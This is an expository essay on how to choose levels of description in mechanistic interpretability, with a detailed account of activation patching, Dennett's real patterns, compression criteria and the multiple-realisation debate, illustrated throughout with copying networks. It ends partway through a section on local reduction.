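# Choosing the level of description for interpretability: circuits versus higher-level causal patterns

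## Circuits, algorithms and other levels at which a network can be described

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs by examining the computation inside it. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, until it performs well. The developers can read all of these numbers but usually still cannot say how the network does its task. So researchers describe the network in other terms, for instance as a circuit made of a few of its parts, or as an algorithm that many different circuits could carry out. Each of these is a level of description, meaning a choice of variables, fine or coarse, for describing how the network works. Researchers and philosophers disagree about which level describes something real, and about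 whether the coarser descriptions are a proper target for research or only shorthand for the finer ones.

### The parts of a transformer

A network's weights are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes afresh for each input. Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common scheme, in an example from Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Every layer adds two things to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, and an MLP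 block (for "multi-layer perceptron") transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole process as a sum:

stream after a layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

Because components only add to the residual stream, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything earlier components have added. This is why it makes sense to ask what a particular head contributed.

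Individual neurons, the units inside an MLP block, often respond to several unrelated things, and so do attention heads. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that networks do not naturally divide into their architectural components. Much of the field therefore studies features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space that spans many neurons. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the model's behaviour in the corresponding way.

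A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components and connections that reproduces a given behaviour. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, though they can also be features, and the edges show which components read the output of which others. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task, and acknowledges that the result varies with how the researcher draws the graph, selects the edges and measures success. A circuit is already a higher-level description than the weights, since a circuit diagram shows an attention head, which contains thousands of weights, as a single node.

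### Swapping activity between two inputs

The standard experiment for finding circuits is the interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching. The experimenter replaces part of a network's activity on one input with the activity it has on another, and sees what happens to the output. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give a small example that takes three runs:

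1. The model receives "The capital of France is" and answers "Paris". The experimenter stores all its activations.
2. The model receives "The capital of Germany is" and answers "Berlin".
3. The model receives the Germany prompt again, but this time the experimenter overwrites the activation of one component, perhaps a single attention head, with the value stored from the France run.

If the probability of "Paris" rises in the third run, that component carries information that affects the answer. Repeating the swap for every component shows which of them affect it.

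The swap can go in either direction. Putting a stored correct value into a run on the altered prompt tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour, while putting the altered value into the correct run tests whether the behaviour needs the component. Suppose two heads do the same job and either one is enough. Restoring one of them brings back the right answer, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still does the job. An experimenter who ran only the second test would leave both heads out of the circuit.

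All this takes more work than probing, an older technique in which a researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property from a network's activations. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples without concluding that the pond uses the word for anything.

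### Explanation by intervention

The preference for swapping over probing rests on interventionism, a theory of causation that philosophers associate mainly with James Woodward. Roughly, X explains Y if changing X would change Y. In Millière and Buckner's more careful version, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable in the system stays fixed. If X causes Y, intervening on Y does not change X.

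The definition puts no limit on how fine or coarse X can be. X could be the output of one head, a vector of perhaps a hundred numbers, or it could be a variable with two values, "the prompt is about France" and "the prompt is about Germany". The second is a higher-level variable, because each of its values groups together many different low-level states of the network. When the experimenter patches the head in the capital-city example, both variables change, since the new vector comes from a run about France. The output changes too. This result is consistent both with the claim that this exact vector caused "Paris" and with the claim that any vector representing France would have done the same. To decide between them, the experimenter needs to patch in vectors from other prompts about France, and then needs some principle for choosing which variable counts as the cause.

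### Marr's levels, and what "level" means

Most discussions of levels in interpretability start from David Marr, a computational neuroscientist who argued in his book *Vision* (1982) that understanding any information-processing machine means answering three kinds of question. The computational level concerns what the machine does and why that is the right thing to do. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure that turns one into the other. The implementation level concerns how a physical system carries out that procedure. Marr's example was a cash register, which does addition at the computational level. At the algorithmic level, it might use Arabic numerals and carry when a column exceeds nine. At the implementation level, the digits might be positions of a notched metal wheel or voltages in an electronic circuit.

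An explanation at the computational level can account for a model's behaviour without mentioning any of its components. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe tests in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29. The researchers favour the explanation that training rewarded the model for predicting likely text, and that "30" appears in text much more often than "29".

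Researchers disagree about where circuits belong in this scheme. Ku and colleagues put them at the implementation level, together with neurons and activation patching. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) does the same, and argues that circuit studies need to be accompanied by careful analysis of behaviour and algorithms. Millière and Buckner say that mechanistic interpretability, circuits included, aims at the algorithmic level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reserve the implementation level for the matrix multiplications and the hardware that runs them, which researchers already understand more or less completely. Others have applied the scheme to training instead of to the trained network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a version in which the learning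 algorithm is the algorithmic level and the architecture is part of the implementation level.

In *Marr's Three Levels*, the philosopher Ron McClamrock (1991) argues that Marr's scheme runs together two different changes. One is a change of grain, in which a description breaks the parts of a system into smaller parts. The other is a change of context, from what a part does for the whole system to what it is taken by itself. The context can change while the grain stays the same. Machine code and assembly language, for example, correspond almost line for line, but assembly language also records the role each number plays, as a command in one place and as data in another. McClamrock therefore rejects the idea that there are exactly three levels. A system has as many levels of organisation as it turns out to have, and at each of them one can ask about the structure itself, its contribution to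 the whole, and what implements its basic parts. On this view, most of the dispute over circuits goes away, because a circuit of attention heads is an implementation relative to the rule it carries out and something closer to an algorithm relative to the weights.

Size is another source of confusion about levels. Craver's *Levels* separates the many meanings scientists give the word, including the size of objects, the relation of part to whole, and realisation, where one thing has a higher-level property by virtue of having a lower-level one. Craver places Marr's levels in the last group. They are different descriptions of the same system, so it would be odd to say that the algorithm causes the computation. Which computation a procedure performs also depends on context, since a procedure for subtraction performs division if its inputs are logarithms. Eronen, in *Levels of Organization*, would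 replace the idea of levels of organisation with the simpler notions of scale and composition.

For a neural network, at least three meanings need keeping apart:

- **Size of parts.** A neuron is part of an MLP block, which is part of a layer.
- **Amount of detail.** One can give the output of a head as a full vector, or say only which earlier token it picks out. The head is the same size either way.
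- **Kind of question.** One can ask what a head is for, by what procedure it works, or which numbers carry the procedure out.

"Level of description" refers to how detailed a description is, which doesn't depend on how much of the network it covers. A coarse variable with only two values can be encoded in one direction of one attention head's output, and the complete list of weights, the finest description there is, covers the entire network.

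### What makes interpretability "mechanistic"

The term "mechanistic interpretability" doesn't settle which level of description the field is after, because it has several definitions. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses of the word "mechanistic". In a narrow technical sense, mechanistic work discovers the causal mechanisms that lead from input to output through a network's internal representations. In a broad technical sense, it is any work that looks inside a model. The other two senses are social. One covers all work from a particular community that grew up around AI safety, and the other covers interpretability research in general. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. Some researchers have since set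 a stricter standard than the narrow technical sense by requiring a complete causal pathway from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this would exclude most of the field's early work.

Barez and colleagues stay close to the narrow sense. They require that the work study a model's internals and that it support causal claims by intervening. Neither criterion limits how coarse the variables may be.

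Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and require four things of a mechanistic explanation:

- It is *model-level*: it concerns the network alone, leaving out the surrounding product with its prompts, tools and sampling rules.
- It is *ontic*, which means that it refers to entities that really exist. The contrast is with a convenient idealisation that helps people predict.
- It is *causal-mechanistic*. It follows the process step by step without gaps, where other explanations might cite a correlation, a general law or a purpose (as when someone says that the heart is for pumping blood).
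- It is *falsifiable*, so that some possible result would show it to be wrong.

Interpretability researchers also want the intermediate steps of an explanation to match the network's intermediate activity, since two systems can produce the same outputs through different computations.

The ontic condition matters most for the choice of level. If only weights and activations are real, it rules out algorithms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi clearly do not intend that, since they look for explanations at Marr's algorithmic and computational levels and compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. Yet they also hold that the right precision depends on the interpreter's purpose, so someone who needs a safety guarantee should use a finer description than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. These positions are compatible if a network has real structure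 at several degrees of precision and the interpreter's purpose only selects among them, but that is a substantial claim about networks that the definition does not establish.

### Two networks that copy

The problem arises in a simple task studied by Makou and colleagues. A run of tokens appears and later begins again, as in A B C D … A B C, and the model must continue with D. Transformers commonly do this with induction heads. An earlier head marks each position with the preceding token. A later head then attends to the position marked C, which holds D, and raises the probability of D.

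Two networks might both copy in this way. In the first, one head in the second layer does the marking and one in the fifth does the search. In the second, training happened to produce a different arrangement, with different heads in different layers and three of them sharing the search. Disabling the search head in layer five ruins copying in the first network, but disabling the head in the same position in the second doesn't affect copying, because that head does something else. At the level of heads, the same behaviour has different causes in the two networks.

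We can also describe both networks with a coarser variable, "the token that followed the earlier match". If an interchange intervention replaces this variable's value with the value from an input where that token was K, both networks answer K. The same causal pattern, meaning a statement of what changes when something else is changed, therefore holds of both. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, in which relevantly different lower-level processes carry out the same higher-level one.

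A third network shows that the coarser description can still distinguish between networks. Suppose that in this network's training data the repeat always began fifty tokens after the original, and the network learned to copy from a fixed distance back. On sequences like those, it gives the same answers as the other two. One extra token in the gap makes it give the wrong answer, while the other two still answer correctly. The three networks therefore have three different circuits and two different algorithms, but they all behave the same way on sequences of the kind the third was trained on.

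Someone who thinks the heads explain everything will count three mechanisms and treat "matching" as a convenient label for the first two. The reply is that this doesn't explain why those two networks succeed and fail on the same inputs. That reply depends on how well "matching" describes both networks. McClamrock points out that a higher-level description is an idealisation, and it has to stay close enough to what the system does under normal working conditions. A device that overflows only on astronomically large sums is still an adder, while one that goes wrong on anything above 7 probably is not. If the second network's three heads missed the match on a fifth of ordinary inputs, and the first network's did not, the case for a single mechanism would be much weaker. McClamrock doubts that there is any general rule for how close the fit must be.

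## When a pattern counts as real

One way to decide how closely a higher-level description must fit is to count bits. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every detail. Dennett, a philosopher of mind, was asking whether beliefs exist. Most philosophers thought that beliefs were either structures in the brain or fictions. He wanted a position in between, and argued for it from simpler cases.

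### Bar codes and gliders

The simplest case is a set of six printed frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program produced all six by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars, then adding random errors, from about 1% in the cleanest frame to 50% in the noisiest. The bars are visible in every frame except the noisiest, which looks like static.

Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. The cleanest frame can be sent in a much shorter message, such as "bar code, except at dots 57, 88 and a few others". The list of exceptions grows with the noise. At 50% noise, the message is on average slightly longer than 900 bits, because it describes a pattern and then lists enough exceptions to erase it. Dennett uses the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of a random series as one with no description shorter than itself. He therefore counts a pattern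 as real if some description is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Giving each frame a short name doesn't count as a description, since a code with names for every possible 900-dot frame needs names 900 bits long.

The sixth frame contains no bar code by this test, even though the bar-code program made it. The test depends only on the data, not on how they were produced or who is looking at them. A frame with 10% noise looks random to a person when it is rewritten as hexadecimal digits, but the regularity is still there.

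Dennett's next case is the Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and every other cell will be off. Although no cell moves, an arrangement of five on cells called the glider reappears one square further along the diagonal every four ticks. Another arrangement, the eater, destroys gliders that run into it. Someone who thinks in gliders and eaters can predict the grid without computing each cell, but the predictions can be wrong because stray debris can break either object.

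The grid can even hold a general-purpose computer, on the order of 10¹³ cells in size. Suppose it is playing chess. An observer could predict its behaviour by calculating every cell, by treating the arrangement as a machine that manipulates symbols, or by working out White's best move. Dennett calls these the physical, design and intentional stances. The intentional stance, which treats a system as acting on beliefs and desires, requires far less computation than the others, but its predictions fail when the program plays badly. People use it on one another all the time. Anyone can predict that a person will duck to avoid a thrown brick, and nobody could do it by tracing photons and neurotransmitters. On this view, a belief is a pattern in behaviour, and it is real for the same reason that a glider is.

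### Why two observers can both be right

In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a noisy frame. Jones uses the plain bar code and expects to be wrong about a third of the time. Brown uses a more complicated pattern that captures some of the order in what Jones treats as noise, and is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says that Jones's pattern is mere appearance. Jones answers that the simple pattern takes less work, which allows more bets, and that the money is real. Dennett thinks neither has refuted the other, because the better trade between simplicity and error depends on how much money errors lose and how much effort the calculation takes.

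Here Brown's pattern includes Jones's. In Dennett's harder case, Brown and Jones interpret the same person, Ella. Their interpretations agree on most of what she believes and predict equally well over the long run, but Brown's implies that she will kill herself and Jones's implies that she won't. If she does, Jones can attribute the wrong prediction to noise, as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether she would order the steak. An interpretation can still be plainly wrong, for instance if its defender has to invent ever stranger beliefs to save it. But Dennett holds that two good interpretations could disagree on crucial cases with no deeper fact to decide between them. He applies this to machines too. Two people might agree on everything a device will do but attribute different programs to it, and so disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Dennett thinks there is no answer to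 which program it is really running.

### The bit count for a copying network

The copying task from the previous section gives a numerical example of the criterion. Suppose a network has a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and answers 1,000 prompts in which a sequence begins to repeat. Sender and receiver both have the prompts, so the message only has to convey the answers. Each answer takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the full list takes 10,000 bits.

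The alternative is to send the rule "answer with the token that followed the earlier match", followed by the exceptions. Say the rule takes 200 bits in some programming language. If *k* answers break it, the message needs 10 bits to state *k*, enough bits to pick out which *k* of the 1,000 prompts they are, and 10 bits for each actual answer:

total = 200 + 10 + log₂(number of ways to choose *k* prompts from 1,000) + 10*k*

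With 50 exceptions this is 200 + 10 + 282 + 500 = 992 bits, a tenth of the list.

The rule does much worse if there are only two possible answers. Suppose the experimenter picks prompts where the right answer is always one of two tokens, and the network never gives any other. The list now takes only 1,000 bits. The exceptions also take fewer bits, because a wrong answer must be the other token, so the 10*k* term disappears.

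| Answers that break the rule | Rule plus exceptions, 1,024 possible answers (list: 10,000 bits) | Rule plus exceptions, 2 possible answers (list: 1,000 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 992 | 492 |
| 200 | 2,927 | 927 |
| 250 | 3,516 | 1,016 |
| 500 | 6,205 | 1,205 |

With two possible answers, the rule stops saving bits once about 240 answers in 1,000 break it. With 1,024 possible answers, it keeps saving bits until about 950 in 1,000 break it, because a network that ignored the earlier sequence would produce the right token only about once in 1,000 prompts. So a network that missed the match on a fifth of its inputs would still contain the copying pattern. Saying that it contains the pattern is a much weaker claim than saying that it works the same way as a network that never misses.

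Brown's kind of refinement can also reduce the total number of bits. Suppose that 150 of 200 errors come from prompts with two earlier matches, and that adding a 300-bit clause describing what the network does there corrects them. The total falls from 2,927 bits to 1,292. If a clause of the same length removed only 10 of 50 errors, the total would rise from 992 bits to 1,148, and the clause would be fitting noise.

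Bédard and Bergeron (2022) give the general form of this calculation in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*. They define a model of data *x* as any set *S* of possible data strings that includes *x*. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*S*) is the length of the shortest program that produces the set, and picking *x* out of it takes a further log₂|*S*| bits, where |*S*| is the number of strings in the set. In the copying example, *S* contains every list of answers that breaks the rule in exactly *k* places. The 210 bits that state the rule and *k* describe *S*, and the other bits pick out the actual list. Possible models range from the set of all possible lists, which is easy to describe but captures nothing, to a set containing only the actual list, which captures everything, including the noise.

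Between these extremes, Bédard and Bergeron plot the size of the smallest available set against the number of bits allowed for describing it. They treat several sharp drops in this curve as the mark of emergence. A drop occurs where adding a little detail to the model removes a lot of the remainder. Data with several drops can therefore support several levels of description without an observer having to impose them.

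### Prediction, redundancy and usefulness

James Ladyman and Don Ross thought that Dennett's test let in too much. Their book *Every Thing Must Go* (2007) gives a stricter definition, which McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, quotes and criticises. Most of it comes from Dennett. A real pattern must be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about cases outside the data where someone found it, as Jones's and Brown's patterns do when they bet on the next dot. Its description must also take less computation to unpack than the bit-by-bit list. What Ladyman and Ross added is that no other real pattern may deliver the same predictions more cheaply. (Their measure is logical depth, which is roughly the computing time that a short description needs to reproduce the data.)

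Projectibility excludes a rule fitted to 1,000 prompts that fails on the next 1,000. The added condition is meant to exclude redundant rules. For example, "On prompts about animals, the network copies the token after the match" is true and saves bits, but the general rule already covers it.

Suñé and Martínez argue in *Real patterns and indispensability* that Ladyman and Ross's wording fails to exclude redundant patterns. A pattern is redundant if a researcher could ignore it without losing information about the data. Suñé and Martínez's version uses conditional complexity, *K*(*S*|*T*), the length of the shortest program that produces a string *S* when given another string *T* as input. The difference *K*(*S*) − *K*(*S*|*T*) measures how much *T* reveals about *S*. They also point out that most patterns in science are partial. For example, biologists study stretches of DNA that are rich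 in one pair of bases, though knowing where these stretches lie is not nearly enough to reconstruct a genome. A copying rule is also partial, because it covers a tiny share of what a language model does.

Another way to tighten the criterion is to apply it to variables instead of strings. Abbott's *Emergence Explained* quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who counts one set of variables as emerging from another if the first set is a function of the second and can be predicted more efficiently. Any higher-level variable of a network meets the first condition, because the network's activations determine its value.

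David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, judges whether a pattern is real by its usefulness rather than by a bit count. A sealed box of fluid holds about 10²⁴ atoms, and describing all their positions and velocities takes 6 × 10²⁴ numbers. Fluid dynamics needs only a few smooth functions for density, pressure and temperature. The atomic description contains isolated points in empty space and nothing continuous, so Wallace (2024) argues in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* that the fluid is a pattern in what the atoms do, not simply the atoms taken together. He counts such a pattern as real if theories that include it explain and predict well, a test he calls Dennett's criterion. Physicists treat phonons, the quanta of sound in a crystal, as real on the same grounds.

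Wallace also argues against treating everything above the bottom level as fiction. Atoms rest on quantum fields, and today's field theories approximate something still unknown, so every entity science has confirmed would count as fiction. The argument is weaker for neural networks, where the weights and activations completely describe the computation. But weights are themselves patterns in the voltages of chips, so anyone who dismisses algorithms merely because they are higher-level has to explain why weights should be exempt.

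### Natural latents

These criteria still allow two observers to describe the same data with different variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when one observer's variable is guaranteed to be recoverable from the other's. Alice and Bob each have a statistical model of the same observations, split into parts X₁ and X₂. Their models make the same predictions about these parts but may explain them with different unobserved variables, or latents. Both models must satisfy the first of the two conditions below. Alice's latent Λ is a natural latent if it also satisfies the second.

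- **Mediation.** Λ accounts for everything the parts have in common, so the parts are independent once Λ is known: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Each part is enough by itself to determine Λ: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). In the approximate version, H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each part, where H is the uncertainty about Λ that remains, in bits, and ε is a small number.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any large chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives no information about a distant one. The unknown bias of a die mediates between single rolls but isn't redundant, since one roll isn't enough to determine the bias.

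The main theorem is that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. Because Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, it contains all the information they share. Either part alone determines a natural latent, so that latent is shared information and Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, Bob could choose either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two. The guarantee therefore holds only if each part determines Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition. If both observers have natural latents, their latents carry the same information.

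Suppose two groups of heads in a copying network each carry the token to be copied and otherwise vary independently. The token is then a natural latent over the two groups, and any variable that fully explains their correlation must contain it. This is not guaranteed if only one group carries the token. The observers must also agree on how to divide the network into parts, and many divisions have no natural latent. An exact natural latent requires some function of one part, X₁, to always equal some function of the other, X₂, though the theorems tolerate small errors. The result also does not settle the dispute over Ella, because the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, and Brown and Jones make different ones.

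### Too many patterns

McAllister argues that no criterion separates real patterns from spurious ones. Any data set is the sum of any pattern of the same length and a remainder, so it contains every possible pattern at some level of noise. In measurements of sea level, for example, oceanographers find an ellipsoid caused by the Earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys caused by uneven gravity, and small local differences caused by tides and wind. The hills and valleys make the sea about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. McAllister concludes that all patterns have an equal claim to reflect something in the world.

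The data E can always be written as a pattern A plus a remainder R, but this doesn't always save bits. If A is an arbitrary string, describing it takes about as many bits as describing the data, and the remainder adds more. The rule "always answer K" would be right for about one of the 1,000 copying prompts, and sending it with its exceptions would take more bits than sending the list. Requiring compression therefore excludes nearly all of McAllister's patterns. Several will usually survive, which Dennett accepts. McAllister objects that Ladyman and Ross's added condition leaves at most one real pattern in any data set, and that they give no reason to expect only one.

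McAllister's argument about noise is harder to answer. Suppose some structure in the world produces one pattern, and a second pattern in the same data is spurious. By rearranging the other causes, an experimenter could produce new data that the spurious pattern compresses better than the first does. Dennett can accept this, since he has already said that the noisiest frame contains no bar code. But it is a problem for people who study a network, because they usually want to know what produced its behaviour. *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks* (Kieval, 2022) describes a case from brain imaging in which activity in one visual region distinguished faces from bodies. The distinction faded as researchers included more of the less responsive voxels (the small cubes into which a scan divides tissue), and at 10,000 voxels it had almost disappeared.

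The best way to check that a pattern isn't just noise is to look for it in more than one kind of data. Ladyman argues in *Patterns All The Way Up* that scientists accept an object as real when independent measurements converge on it. They accepted atoms, for example, once very different methods had given the same value for Avogadro's number. Interpretability researchers are well placed to run this kind of check because they choose the inputs and can record every activation. A rule that holds across many kinds of prompt and also shows up inside the network is unlikely to fit by chance.

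### The choice of coding language

The copying rule's length of 200 bits depends on the programming language assumed. In a language with a built-in command for matching, the rule might take only five bits. In a very bare language it might take 2,000, and then the list of 1,000 two-way answers would be shorter even if the network never made a mistake. So whether the pattern counts as real seems to depend on the language used to describe it.

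The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which Bédard and Bergeron state as *K*ᵤ(*x*) ≤ *K*ᵥ(*x*) + *C*, where U and V are general-purpose languages and *C* is the length of a program in U that simulates V, which doesn't depend on the data. Listing a million two-way answers takes a million bits. If a rule predicts them with 5% exceptions, encoding the exceptions takes about 286,000 bits, so the rule and its exceptions are shorter than the list whether the rule takes 200 bits or 2,000.

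This works well for behaviour that researchers can sample as often as they like, but less well for rare behaviour, where *C* may be larger than the whole data set. Someone could also design a language to make random data count as compressible. Suñé and Martínez cite the usual answer, that this bias becomes negligible if the machine that defines the language is small enough. Also, no program can compute *K* for arbitrary data. A researcher can prove that a pattern exists by producing a short description, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there is no pattern.

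Complexity can also go unnoticed in the step that translates raw data into the pattern's terms. According to a summary by Geometry Matters, the philosopher Tyler Millhouse argues that a pattern is less likely to be real the more complex the interpretation it requires. For a network, this would mean counting the bits needed to specify which activations stand for which variable, as well as the bits in the rule.

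### Behaviour and internal causes

So far the copying rule has compressed a list of answers, which the network might have produced in some quite different way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a similar view about beliefs, that they are real only if the pattern in behaviour also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett replied with a second set of frames. The first has black dots scattered at random, more densely around five positions. A simple procedure then picks small windows at random and turns every dot in a window to the majority colour. After many repetitions sharp-edged bars appear, although nothing in the procedure specifies bars. The example shows that a system can produce a clean pattern without having a matching component inside.

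Dennett also argued that such patterns have causal power. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning to passers-by predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour or typeface does. In his view, finding a predictive pattern of this kind is already finding a causal power, because someone can vary the meaning and watch the crowd change.

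That is a good answer about the causes of behaviour as seen from outside, but it doesn't help much in choosing between hypotheses about the inside. The network that copies from fifty tokens back gives the same answers as a matching network on its usual prompts, so both rules compress those answers. Changing the fifty-token gap makes the networks' answers differ, so projectibility can distinguish the two rules. But an enormous lookup table could agree with the matching network on every prompt up to some length, and the answers to those prompts wouldn't distinguish the table from the network.

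Researchers can apply the criterion to activations instead, since Dennett's definition does not restrict the data to outputs. If the variable "token after the match" helps to compress a layer's activity, that layer carries information about the token. But the network may never use that information, which is also a problem for probing. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions have the same limit because they concern only probabilities. Ladyman makes a related complaint about the Game of Life as a model for science, because its cells do not really interact and the mechanism that makes it work is hidden in the computer that runs it. Experimenters need interchange interventions to find out whether later layers use the information about that token.

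## Multiple realisation and the reductionist reply

The two copying networks that match tokens with different heads suggest another argument for higher-level descriptions that doesn't depend on how many bits a description saves. If the same process can run on different mechanisms, it isn't identical to any one of them, and an account of one mechanism leaves out what they share. Philosophers have debated this inference since the 1960s, mostly in relation to minds and brains. Reductionists reject it because they hold that lower-level mechanisms provide the whole explanation and that higher-level descriptions are at best shorthand.

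### From pain to economics

In a 1967 paper, later reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975), Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. If pain is a particular physical-chemical state, then mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that feel pain must all be capable of that state, and no creature incapable of pain can ever be in it. Putnam admits that such a state might exist. Octopuses and mammals evolved nearly identical eyes from different kinds of cell, so evolution could also have produced the same pain state more than once. But the theory covers all mental states, so it would be false if even one of them, such as hunger, took different physical forms in an octopus and a mammal.

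The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the argument in three steps:

1. Distinct physical kinds can realise at least some mental kinds.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realise a mental kind, it is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state. A table defines such a state by listing the probability of each action and each next state for every input the organism might receive. The table doesn't specify what the states are made of.

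Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) extended the argument from states to laws. The special sciences are all the sciences other than basic physics. Fodor attacks an account of reduction on which reducing the law "S₁ brings about S₂" to physics takes a physical law, "P₁ brings about P₂", and two bridge laws that link S₁ to P₁ and S₂ to P₂. His example is Gresham's law in economics, usually stated as "bad money drives out good". Some of the exchanges it covers involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some dollar bills, and some signing a cheque. Fodor accepts that each exchange is a physical event. But the only physical description that fits them all is a long list joined by "or", and he denies that such a list is a natural kind, meaning a category that can appear in laws. For example, he accepts as laws that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis and that friction causes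 heat, but he doesn't think it is a law that sunlight on green plants or friction causes carbohydrate synthesis or heat.

This account also explains why higher-level laws have exceptions. If a realiser of S₁ fails to produce any realiser of S₂, the higher-level law fails even though no physical law does. Fodor still values lower-level research. He thinks the real purpose of reduction is to find the mechanisms by which events conform to higher-level laws, and these mechanisms may differ from case to case. A researcher who traces how one network copies tokens is looking for roughly this kind of mechanism.

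### Jade

Jaegwon Kim accepted that mental states have many realisers and argued that this counted against Fodor. His example in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992) is jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose millions of samples have confirmed "jade is green", but every sample turns out to have been jadeite. We would then have no evidence about nephrite. "Jade is green" is two laws joined together, and evidence for one doesn't carry over to the other, so it isn't projectible in the sense that Ladyman and Ross require of real patterns.

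Ned Block, who defends much of the anti-reductionist position, gives a medical version in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (1996). If ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis, it has also helped 50,000 people who have "arthritis or lupus", but nobody should conclude that it helps with lupus. Any category can be split this way. Emeralds, for example, are all either African or non-African. Kim replies that this is a problem only when the parts differ in ways that matter.

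He then asks how pain differs from jade. On the functional view, to be in pain is to have one of the states that play a certain role, so pain amounts to the long "or" list of its realisers. If such a list can't appear in laws, neither can pain, and there is no general science of pain. If it can, Fodor's objection to reducing pain to the list disappears. Kim adds an argument from causal powers. Each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of its realiser, and science sorts things into kinds by their causal powers, so pains with unlike realisers belong to different kinds. (His causal exclusion argument, that lower-level causes leave higher-level ones no work to do, is a separate one.)

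The worry is practical when applied to networks. Someone who has studied a hundred copying networks that each use a single search head may know nothing about networks that spread the search across three heads.

In *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock rejects Kim's conclusion that multiply realisable kinds are not proper scientific kinds. Fodor's later response to Kim included the question "why is there anything except physics?" Loewer (2009) takes that question as his title and complains that Fodor wavers between a point about what people can know and a point about how the world is. Fodor's original paper gives a better answer, which is that any two things, however different physically, have indefinitely many properties in common, and some of these may support laws.

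Whether a generalisation carries over therefore depends on what it is about. Tolerance of longer gaps carries over from one matching network to the other, while the effect of disabling a particular head does not. Kim could object that the first generalisation is empty, because tolerance of longer gaps is part of what "matching" means. Block reports that Kim takes a similar view of pain, holding that what all its realisers share is as superficial as what all sleeping pills share, namely that they cause sleep. The objection seems right where the shared description only restates the behaviour, but it is less convincing where the description predicts something that played no part in classifying the networks, such as the effect of an intervention on an intermediate variable.

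### Reducing one structure at a time

Reductionists can also accept Putnam's conclusion and deny that it matters. David Lewis made this reply in 1969, using a lottery as an example. "There is only one winning number", "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" sound inconsistent, but they are consistent if the first means per week, the second this week and the third last week. In the same way, pain can be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs.

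Kim calls this local reduction. Its bridge laws have the form "in systems with structure S, mental state M occurs if and only if physical state P does". Human pain reduces to a state of human brains, and Martian pain to whatever physical state realises it in Martians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that temperature, a textbook case of successful reduction, works the same way. Temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas, but it is something different in a solid, where the molecules can only vibrate in place, and different again in a plasma. A circuit analysis is local in the same sense when it identifies "the token after the match" with one direction in the output of one head of one network.

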